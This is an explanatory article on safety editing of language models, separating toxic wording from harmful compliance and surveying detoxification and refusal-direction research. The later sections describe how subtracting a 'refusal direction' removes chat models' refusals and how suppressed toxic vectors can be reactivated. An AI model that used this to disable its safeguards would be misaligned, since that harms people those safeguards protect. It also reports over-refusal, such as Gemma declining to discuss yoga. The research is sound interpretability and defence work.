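# Toxic Language and Harmful Compliance as Targets for Safety Editing of Language Models

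## Two different failures called "toxic"

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and it learns abusive language along with grammar and facts. Safety editing is one family of methods for stopping a trained model from producing text that hurts people or helps them hurt others. It leaves most of the model unchanged and alters either a small set of its weights, the numbers set during training, or the activity inside the network while it runs. Researchers usually call the purpose of such an edit detoxification and the unwanted text toxic.

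The word "toxic" is used for two failures that need separate names. *Toxic wording* is insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful language in a model's output, whatever the request was. *Harmful compliance* is real help with a dangerous or illegal task, in any tone.

The usual definition of toxic wording comes from comment moderation. Perspective API, an automated comment scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) applied this definition to language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) did too, but warned that it covers only one aspect of the harm such models can do. The definition does not cover harmful compliance. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*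 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" as an example of a question that a safe model refuses. A polite, accurate answer would not count as toxic under Perspective's definition, because it would not make people leave a discussion.

| | Civil wording | Toxic wording |
|---|---|---|
| **No harmful help** | Neither failure. Asked how long to boil an egg, the model answers "About eight minutes." | Toxic wording alone. Asked the same, it answers "Eight minutes, you idiot." |
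| **Harmful help** | Harmful compliance alone. Asked where to sell stolen art, the model politely suggests suitable buyers. | Both failures. It suggests the buyers and calls the user a clueless crook. |

A civil refusal of the stolen-art question belongs in the same cell as the plain answer about the egg, and a refusal that insults the person asking belongs one cell to the right. The two failures also need different repairs. The rude egg answer needs new wording for the same information. The polite stolen-art answer needs its information removed, which an edit that only made the model more courteous would not do.

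### Continuing text and answering requests

Toxic wording is the typical failure of a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Gehman and colleagues measured it with sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. They scored the sentences with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and kept the first half of each as a prompt. Each model completed each of the 100,000 prompts 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and a completion counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced at least one toxic completion for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3 did no better, at 87% and 50%, although it has 175 billion parameters and the GPT-2 version tested has about 117 million. Some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text broke off at an awkward place, such as after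 "full of".

Much of this comes from the training text. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained it again after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.05. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic completion fell from 44% to 17%. However, the filter kept only 22% of the documents.

Harmful compliance requires a model that treats text as a request. A pure base model given the stolen-art question may continue with a second question or the rest of an imagined forum thread, because nothing in its training marks the text as a request. That changed with models like InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank a model's outputs and trained the model further on the rankings. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT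 to those of the full GPT-3, and the new models also produced less toxic output. A model that reliably answers what people ask will also answer harmful questions unless something stops it, but it can also decline to answer.

The contrast is one of degree, though. *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. The post counted any reply that opened with a stock phrase like "I cannot" as a refusal. The prompts, which present each instruction as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, may partly explain the base models' refusals, since a refusal is a plausible next line in such a dialogue. Commenters also doubted that all three were pure base models, since some developers filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data or mix instruction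 data into it. One commenter tested Pythia, an older model trained on a public corpus, and found a refusal rate of 13%.

### How "detoxification" changed its meaning

"Toxic" first described the continuations that base models generated. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM, 2019) has a section headed "Language Detoxification". Its method attaches a small toxicity classifier to GPT-2 and, at each step of generation, shifts the model's internal activity so that the classifier detects less toxicity. On three short prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, steering changed the share of toxic samples from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%. On prompts that an algorithm had optimized to draw out racist text, the share fell much further, from 63.6% to 4.6%.

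Gehman and colleagues used the word in the same way a year later. They compared several ways of "detoxifying" GPT-2's completions. On non-toxic prompts, the 48% rate fell to 43% with a list of banned words, to 23% with further training on non-toxic documents, and to 17% with PPLM, which they had the resources to test on only a tenth of the prompts. Each method aimed for a less toxic ending to the same sentence, not a refusal to finish it. Related work rewrites finished sentences. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that the main English dataset for this task holds more than 10,000 toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases, and that evaluators check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Keeping the meaning is close to the opposite of what a harmful answer calls for.

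The meaning of "detoxify" shifted in 2024, as two papers from that year show. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic wording in a GPT-2 model and offered their findings as an explanation of why people can get round the safety training of chat models. Wang and colleagues then cited that work as a reason to look for better ways of editing chat models, but they used "detoxify" to mean making a model refuse. Their edit succeeds when the reply to a harmful question changes from unsafe to safe. To produce the safe replies, they instructed GPT-4 to open with an apology, say that it could not fulfil the request, and explain why.

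Later work on editing kept the new sense of "toxic". *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer to a question about smuggling goods across borders as "toxic content" and a detoxified model as one that refuses to give it. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of detoxification with RealToxicityPrompts and PPLM, and uses the same word for editing models so that they decline to explain how to hack a cash machine.

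Recent papers still use the older sense. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) counts an output as toxic when Perspective scores it above 50%, and *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on collections of hateful and insulting sentences. Dan and colleagues go further and treat "safety failure" and "toxicity elicitation" as two views of the same problem, reasoning that people elicit toxic text by attacking a model's safety training. This is right for some requests, such as one for a threatening letter, where helping the user means writing the threat. It fits the stolen-art question badly, because a successful attack there produces pleasant prose.

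The easiest way to tell what a paper means by "toxic" is to look at its test material. Papers on toxic wording usually use RealToxicityPrompts, which researchers use to elicit text from a model, and the Jigsaw dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, which they use mainly to train classifiers. Reports of Jigsaw's size vary: Lee and colleagues give 561,808 comments, while Dan and colleagues list about 160,000 English comments for training. Papers on harmful compliance use harmful questions, asked either plainly or inside an attack prompt, which is text wrapped around the question to get a safety-trained model to answer it. The benchmark SafeEdit combines 540 such questions with 48 attack prompts. A careful test also includes harmless requests to check for over-refusal, which is refusing requests that there is no need to refuse. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who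 wants to get better at aiming a slingshot.

### The parts that an edit changes

All these models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds something to it. In the medium-sized GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues studied, the vector has 1,024 entries and goes through 24 layers. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream and a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more likely the model is to produce that word.

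Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a *feed-forward block* works on each token separately. The block stores pairs of vectors, a key $k_i$ and a *value vector* $v_i$, 4,096 pairs per layer in this GPT-2. Leaving out small constants, its effect on the stream $x$ is

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function that, roughly, lets positive numbers through and flattens negative ones to about zero. A key that matches the stream switches its value vector on, and the block adds that vector in proportion to the match.

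In a toy example, the stream has two entries and the vocabulary has two words, "friend" with the vector (1, 0) and "fool" with (0, 1). The stream starts at (2, 1), so the scores are 2 for "friend" and 1 for "fool". Because probability grows with the exponential of the score, "friend" is about 2.7 times as likely as "fool". The block has the key (1, 0) and the value vector (0, 1.5). The key's match with the stream is 2, so the block adds twice the value vector, (0, 3). This moves the stream to (2, 4) and makes "fool" about 7.4 times as likely as "friend".

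In this toy model rudeness varies along (0, 1), and a vector of that kind is called a *direction*. Researchers often find one with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the dot product of the stream with a learned vector and uses the result to answer yes or no. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the Jigsaw comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Lu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect "toxicity", but on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Lee's probe separates abusive comments from civil ones, while Lu's separates requests a model should refuse from requests it should answer, so there is no reason to assume that the two directions are the same.

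Once an editor has a direction, the simplest intervention is to subtract a multiple of it from the stream. Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) from (2, 4) gives (2, 1) again, and "friend" again ranks first. Setting the stream's component along the direction to zero removes the direction entirely, leaving (2, 0). Adding the direction moves the stream the opposite way. These interventions are applied while the model runs, and their effects end when they stop.

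*Weight editing* changes the stored numbers, so the change lasts. The editor could replace the value vector (0, 1.5) with (0, 0), after which no input can make the block push towards "fool". The editor could instead reverse the key to (−1, 0). The result is the same for the stream at (2, 1), because the key no longer matches, but the rude value vector is still in the model and a stream with a negative first entry would activate it. Much of the technique comes from knowledge editing, which researchers developed to correct outdated facts in a model. Those methods often use the entity that a fact is about to locate the weights to edit. Lu and colleagues point out that harmful questions inside attack prompts seldom have such an entity. An editor who wants refusals therefore has to choose the weights some other way.

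Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, adjusts a model's weights using pairs of replies to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The choice of pairs determines which behavior the training targets. Lee and colleagues paired clean continuations with toxic ones, while a developer who wanted refusals would pair a refusal with a compliant answer.

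## Removing toxic wording from GPT-2

GPT-2 only continues text, so researchers can use it to study toxic wording separately from harmful compliance. Lee and colleagues asked which weights in the medium-sized version, which has 355 million parameters, make abusive words more likely, and what preference training with DPO does to those weights. Later studies reused their methods for the first question and revised their answer to the second.

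### Finding the toxic value vectors

The search started from the probe that Lee and colleagues had trained on the Jigsaw comments. They trained it on the last layer's stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, so the probe is a vector $W$ with the same dimension as the stream.

Nothing in GPT-2 itself uses the probe. To find weights inside the model that push the same way, they compared $W$ with every value vector $v$ by cosine similarity,

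$$\cos(v, W) = \frac{v \cdot W}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. This GPT-2 has 98,304 value vectors in all. They kept the 128 most similar to the probe and got similar results with other cutoffs, so the number 128 has no special meaning.

The dot product of a value vector with the model's word vectors shows which words the value vector promotes, whatever the prompt. The value vector closest to the probe, in layer 19, promotes swear words and words for rubbish. Others promote insults to someone's intelligence or character, words of moral condemnation, or sexual terms. Some of these words are milder than the label "toxic" suggests, and a newspaper editorial could use the condemning words without abusing anyone. Lee and colleagues list the top words for seven of the vectors,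 and none of the seven promotes words specific to a dangerous task.

Many of the 128 vectors overlap, so Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. The first direction promotes swear words and insults. The second and third promote sexual terms, and the third mostly concerns women, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. A single "toxicity" direction therefore mixes several kinds of language.

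### Subtracting a vector

To test whether the vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, they subtracted one of them during generation. At each token, the residual stream $x$ at the last layer became $x - \alpha W$, where $W$ is the chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. They used the 1,199 prompts in the "challenge" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, which draw extremely toxic continuations from models, and scored GPT-2's continuations with Perspective.

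Two other measures, perplexity and F1, were used to check for damage to the model's general ability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real text, here Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 21.7 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among about 22 candidates, so lower is better. F1 measures how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the originals. The value of $\alpha$ was set so that each subtraction raised perplexity about as much as DPO did.

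| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Closest value vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| First SVD direction subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

Subtracting a single value vector out of 98,304 lowered toxicity by a third, and subtracting the probe vector lowered it by almost half. Perplexity rose by 7 to 9%. Stronger subtraction raises perplexity further. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with another toxicity scorer in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, raising $\alpha$ by a third lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.310 to 0.250 and raised its perplexity from about 24 to 28.

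The text changes as one would expect from an edit to vocabulary. GPT-2 completes the prompt "Holy" with a swear word. With the layer-19 vector subtracted, it writes "Cow! I've been waiting for this for a while", and after DPO it writes "cow, this is a great book!" Both altered versions complete "You are such a piece of" with "work".

This test shows that the vectors point along a direction that controls abusive words, but not that the 128 value vectors cause GPT-2 to produce abusive text in normal use. Subtracting a vector at the last layer changes word scores almost directly, and it lowers the scores of swear words whether or not the matching value vector was active for that prompt.

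### How DPO suppressed the words

For the DPO run, Lee and colleagues built each pair by prompting GPT-2 with a Wikipedia sentence. GPT-2's own most likely continuation served as the clean text. They generated the toxic text with PPLM, a steering method from 2019, using their probe as the classifier to steer the text towards abuse. This produced 24,576 pairs, and training used about 6,000 of them before results on held-out pairs stopped improving. The labels are rough, and in one pair, about national netball associations, the text labelled toxic is a harmless sentence about a cancelled tournament.

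For each pair, DPO minimizes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_+ - g_-)}\right),$$

where $g_+$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the clean continuation above its value in a frozen copy of the original model, $g_-$ is the same quantity for the toxic continuation, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two grows.

DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors. For every set of weights in the network, including these vectors, the cosine similarity between the versions before and after training was above 0.99. The vectors' activations, however, dropped. Lee and colleagues had both models write 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts and found that the toxic vectors' keys matched the stream less strongly after DPO, because the earlier layers had shifted the stream out of the region where those keys respond.

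The shift comes from many tiny changes. Most value vectors are idle on any given prompt, but in GPT-2 an idle vector's activation is slightly below zero, because $\sigma$ returns small negative numbers for negative inputs. Any change training makes to an idle vector therefore reaches the stream with its sign reversed and at a small fraction of its size. Lee and colleagues noticed this because, to their surprise, the value vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the stream.

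The toy model with the words "friend" and "fool" illustrates this if its stream has a third entry that affects neither word and its key reads only that entry. The key is then (0, 0, 1), the value vector (0, 1.5, 0) and the stream (2, 1, 2). The key's match is 2, so the block adds (0, 3, 0) and "fool" ends up ahead. Now suppose that an earlier layer has 1,000 idle value vectors, each with an activation of −0.1, and that training moves each one by 0.02 along the third entry. Together, these changes add 1,000 × (−0.1) × 0.02 = −2 to that entry. The stream is now (2, 1, 0) when it reaches the key, so the key's match is 0 and "friend" stays ahead, even though the rude value vector is unchanged.

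Lee and colleagues call this a bypass. To confirm that the toxic vectors still worked, they made a small change to the trained model's weights that let the vectors activate again. Toxicity returned to about its original level, and perplexity did not worsen further. They suspect that the changes from preference training are small and widely distributed because the training pushes the model to stay close to the original.

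### How much the toxic vectors explain

The bypass account implies that DPO works mainly by switching off the toxic vectors. Yang and colleagues, including the first author of the original study, tested this by activation patching. In the pre-DPO model, they set each toxic vector's activation to its average value after DPO and changed nothing else. If the account is right, the patched model should produce almost as little toxic text as the DPO model.

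Patching the 256 value vectors closest to the probe achieved only 24% of DPO's effect on GPT-2's toxicity. On the same 1,199 prompts, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210, while the patch lowered it only to 0.465. (These scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and are not comparable with Perspective's.) In three larger pre-trained models, the same patch achieved 16.5% of DPO's effect in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Patching only the vectors that visibly promote toxic words had an even smaller effect.

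Yang and colleagues then looked at every value vector in the network. After DPO, about 58% of those in GPT-2 pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the other 42% pushed it more, for a small net shift away from toxicity. They sorted the 58% into four groups, by whether the vector points towards the probe or away from it and whether its activation was positive or negative before training.

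| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Average change after DPO | Share of the helpful vectors in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards the probe | positive | falls | 6.9% |
| towards the probe | negative | falls further below zero | 39.1% |
| away from the probe | positive | rises | 3.2% |
| away from the probe | negative | rises towards zero | 50.9% |

The bypass account concerns only the first group. Patching that group alone lowered GPT-2's score to 0.407, about two fifths of DPO's effect, so the original mechanism explains part of the effect in this model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same step barely changed the score (0.496 to 0.488). Patching the first and fourth groups together lowered GPT-2's score to 0.216, about level with DPO, and patching all four lowered it to 0.139. That is better than DPO, probably because the patch leaves out the 42% of vectors whose changes increased toxicity.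 However, F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170.

Both teams found small changes across thousands of mostly inactive vectors, but they disagree about what those changes do. In the original account, the changes matter because they keep the residual stream away from the toxic keys. The patching results suggest that much of the effect is direct, with each change slightly lowering the scores of abusive words independently of the toxic vectors. Someone editing the model by hand therefore could not reproduce the effect of preference training by deleting the 128 most suspicious vectors.

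### Choosing which layers to edit

Researchers who edit facts in language models often try to locate the layers that store a fact before changing it. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tries this for toxic wording in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, by applying causal tracing with 1,298 prompts that look innocuous but usually lead to toxic text.

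For each prompt, they first ran the model normally and recorded the probability of the toxic next word. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the most provocative phrase in the prompt, which makes the toxic word less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one point in the network. If the toxic word becomes likely again, that point carries information that the word depends on. The probability recovered most when the restored point was in the first six layers.

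Next they edited the feed-forward weights with MEMIT, a method from knowledge editing. It calculates a weight change that makes a chosen phrase lead to a new output while disturbing the model's other associations as little as possible. As the new output they used either the first word of an inoffensive continuation written by ChatGPT or a canned reply declining to engage with such prompts. The canned reply gave these results:

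| GPT2-XL, edited towards a canned reply | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One random layer (average) | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| One layer chosen by tracing | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| Several layers chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity much more than editing the traced ones, at nearly the same perplexity. Part of that difference is an artefact. After the edit to random layers, one sample text keeps repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the canned reply, and such text gets a low toxicity score because it contains no insults. When Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of continuations for about 100 prompts, the model with several random layers edited scored 2.73 and the one with traced layers edited scored 3.29, despite their similar perplexity.

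Tracing was more useful for deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without naming a replacement. On those roughly 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22% of continuations toxic, with a coherence of 3.82, while editing the same layers left 31% toxic. Das and colleagues tested each edit only on the prompts they had edited, and acknowledge that its effect on other prompts is unknown.

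The experiment measured the toxicity, perplexity and coherence of the output. It did not test whether GPT2-XL had learned to refuse anything, although the canned reply looks like a refusal. GPT2-XL had no existing tendency to refuse, so the reply was just another string of words for the edit to make more likely.

### Removing the directions from the weights

Lee and colleagues ended their study by asking whether an edit could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a method close to this, ProFS, which finds a few toxic directions and permanently removes them from the value vectors in one calculation, without training.

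The input is a set of pairs from the DPO dataset described above. For each layer, ProFS records the model's internal vector for every toxic sentence, as the rows of a matrix $X^+$, and for every clean partner, as the rows of $X^-$. Subtracting one matrix from the other cancels much of what the partners have in common, such as their topic. The method then removes the component along $\mu$, the average of the clean vectors, which mostly encodes commas, articles and other frequent tokens:

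$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}\right).$$

SVD of $T$ gives its main directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in order of importance. In GPT-2 the first two promote swear words and insults, while the third and fourth promote words about opinions, politics and nations. The edit uses only the first two. It replaces each value vector $v$ in the upper layers with

$$v - (v \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (v \cdot u_2)\,u_2,$$

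so that no value vector there can push the stream along either direction. In the original toy model, this is the edit that replaced the value vector (0, 1.5) with (0, 0).

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 on a scale of 100, again measured with Detoxify on the challenge prompts, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. With 50 pairs, it lowered toxicity to 30.6. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity only to about 36, with almost no rise in perplexity. These results support the claim that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but they do not show that it beats DPO in general. Yang and colleagues used all 24,576 pairs and the same scorer, and cut GPT-2's toxicity by 61% with DPO, compared with 44% for ProFS with 500 pairs.

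Removing $\mu$ was essential. Without this step, toxicity fell to 9.9, by far the lowest of any version, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. The choice of layers mattered as much. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the best result, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6.

That is hard to reconcile with the causal tracing result if toxicity has a single location. The models and methods differ, so the conflict may be only apparent. Perhaps the early layers respond to the provocative phrase in the prompt, which tracing picks up, while the later layers turn it into a choice of words, which projection can block. Either way, a layer's importance in tracing does not show that it is the right layer to edit.

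ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs, its toxicity score rose only to 28.2, while DPO's rose to 51.4, worse than the unedited model. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of one row of $T$, which does not change the directions that SVD finds. Uppaal and colleagues also found that DPO's first training step changes the weights partly along the directions that ProFS removes, and that this overlap grows with more data. They therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step.

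### The claim about jailbreaks

Lee and colleagues extend their findings to jailbreaks by arguing that training leaves the unwanted ability in place and only stops the model from using it, so an attacker can make the model use it again. The experiment supports the claim about training for one kind of ability in one small model, but it did not involve a jailbreak. GPT-2 does not follow instructions or refuse requests, and the training did not teach it to refuse, since both texts in every pair continue a sentence from Wikipedia rather than answer a request. There was therefore no refusal for an attack prompt to overcome. The reversal test also required access to the weights, whereas an attack prompt has to work through text alone.

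The explanation could still be right about chat models. Safety training may well leave a model's knowledge of phishing or lock-picking intact while making the model decline to share it. But testing this requires a model that declines, and researchers would need to explain how it decides whether to answer a request. Chat models have a separate internal direction for refusal, which the GPT-2 probe would not be expected to detect. Even so, the analysis of DINM, an editing method that targets refusals, later reused a similar toxicity probe.

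Yang and colleagues also showed how closely the GPT-2 target is tied to vocabulary. They built an edit that copies DPO's pattern without any training. It changes the activations of 55% of the value vectors by 1%, raising those of vectors that point away from the toxicity direction and lowering those of vectors that point towards it. Guided by a probe, the edit reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.203, slightly below DPO's 0.210, without worsening perplexity, though F1 was lower. They then replaced the probe with the average of the model's stored vectors for five swear words minus the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Toxicity still fell to 0.282, and to 0.238 when the edit covered 60% of the vectors.

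Ten words are therefore enough to specify most of what these edits remove. A polite answer about where to sell stolen art contains none of the five swear words and might well contain "thanks" or "welcome". Yang and colleagues measured the toxicity of continuations, but they conclude that safety training leaves "harmful capabilities" thinly masked and that small disruptions anywhere in a model could reactivate harm.

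Uppaal and colleagues come closest to testing the connection between toxic language and harmful compliance. They ask whether their edit removes only toxic words, leaving the model able to express toxic ideas politely, and say that the edited model recognizes malicious intent and refuses by default. Their evidence is Mistral-7B's answers to two questions, one about getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi network and one about building a phishing site. On Wi-Fi, the unedited model advised against it and then began to list steps, while the edited model said only that it could not be done. On phishing, both models began by saying that you can't, and the edited model then said that you can certainly try and that you will probably succeed.

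Even these two answers came from a model they had edited with HH-Golden, not one edited against toxic wording. HH-Golden is a dataset of preferences between answers to users, in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini preferred this model's answers to the original's 78% of the time, but it graded helpfulness, harmlessness and detail together, so the figure does not isolate refusal. They also edited Mistral-7B with the toxicity pairs, and asked that version different questions, such as the origin of a common swear word, which showed that it could still discuss offensive language. They report no answers from it to the questions about Wi-Fi and phishing.

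## How chat models recognize harm and decide to refuse

Unlike GPT-2, chat models are trained after pretraining to refuse harmful requests. Since 2024, researchers have looked for the internal activity behind these refusals, again by adding or removing directions in the residual stream.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins. The refusal direction is the average for the harmful set $H$ minus the average for the harmless set $S$:

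$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p),$$

where $x(p)$ is the stream for prompt $p$ at a given layer. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. If a stream with two entries averaged (5, 1) on the harmful set and (1, 1) on the harmless set, $r$ would be (4, 0). The second entry, which might only reflect that every prompt is an instruction in English, drops out. The calculation gives one vector for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behavior least.

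A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues also tested what happened when they added or removed the direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing the direction made them refuse far fewer. The researchers checked the replies with a list of stock refusal phrases and with a separate classifier that judges whether a text is unsafe. They needed the classifier because a reply without "I'm sorry" may still be harmless or nonsensical.

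These experiments show that the direction helps to cause refusal, but not what it represents. The models refused almost every harmful instruction and answered almost every harmless one, so the two averages differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse. In the yoga reply, the added vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal that the model then gave a reason for.

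### Two positions in the prompt

Telling harm and refusal apart requires harmful prompts that a model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such prompts for three chat models: Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B.

They also compared two positions in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last of the closing tokens, the special tokens that the chat template adds to mark where the instruction ends. Attention lets both positions draw on the whole instruction. Earlier work, including that of Arditi and colleagues, had concentrated on the closing tokens.

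When Zhao and colleagues left out the closing tokens, all three models refused fewer harmful instructions:

| Share of harmful instructions refused | With closing tokens | Without closing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Llama-3's refusals fell by more than a third when the closing template tokens were removed from prompts with the same instructions. This suggests that part of the refusal forms only when the model processes those tokens. The evidence is weak on its own, because removing the tokens also puts the prompt in a format that safety training probably did not cover, and other template changes weaken refusal too.

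The clustering test is more direct. At each layer and at each of the two positions, they averaged the stream over harmful instructions that the model refused and, separately, over harmless instructions that it answered. These averages are the centers of two clusters. A new prompt with stream $h$ then gets the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}),$$

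which is positive when the prompt lies closer to the refused harmful instructions.

The prompts that matter here are the model's mistakes. Some were harmful instructions that the model answered. Others were harmless questions that it refused, from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words in them. Llama-3 declined to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment with a company. If a position encodes harm, the answered harmful instructions should score like other harmful ones. If it encodes refusal, they should score like other answered ones. Their average scores gave a different result at each position:

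| Type of mistake | Last token of the instruction | Last closing token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to answered harmless ones |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful ones |

The residual stream therefore groups prompts by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. This pattern appeared in all three models, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal emerged only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighboring tokens, and only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

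Some of this could reflect style, because the harmless average includes other XSTest questions, whose similar style would pull the refused XSTest questions towards it. But the same refused questions fall on the opposite side at the closing tokens, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

Averaging $s$ over the layers gives each prompt a harmfulness score at the first position and a refusal score at the second. In Llama-2, the two scores rose together for prompts that the model handled correctly. The harmless questions it refused had low harmfulness scores, and many of the harmful instructions it answered had positive ones. Each score measures only which average vector the prompt's internal vector resembles more, although Zhao and colleagues call the scores the model's "beliefs".

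### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless centers at the last token of the instruction. They took the refusal direction at the last closing token. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2, but adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94%, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, perhaps because a sign of harm is not always enough to trigger a refusal.

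Both directions lead to the same visible behavior, so an ordinary request cannot show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues added a question after each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and a negative reply. The model should answer "Certainly" if a direction makes it represent the instruction as more harmful, but still say "No" if the direction only pushes it towards refusing.

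The models normally reply "No" to harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted these replies to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction shifted replies from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results shown for Qwen2 also hold for Llama-3. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with this direction controlling whether a reply is negative more than whether the request counts as harmful.

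The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every token, since it had almost no effect otherwise. They also worded the question differently for different models, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction. They describe the work, which used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, as an existence proof and say that larger models may encode harmfulness and refusal differently.

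The harmfulness direction also varies more with the type of harm than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues calculated both directions for each risk category in a labelled set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

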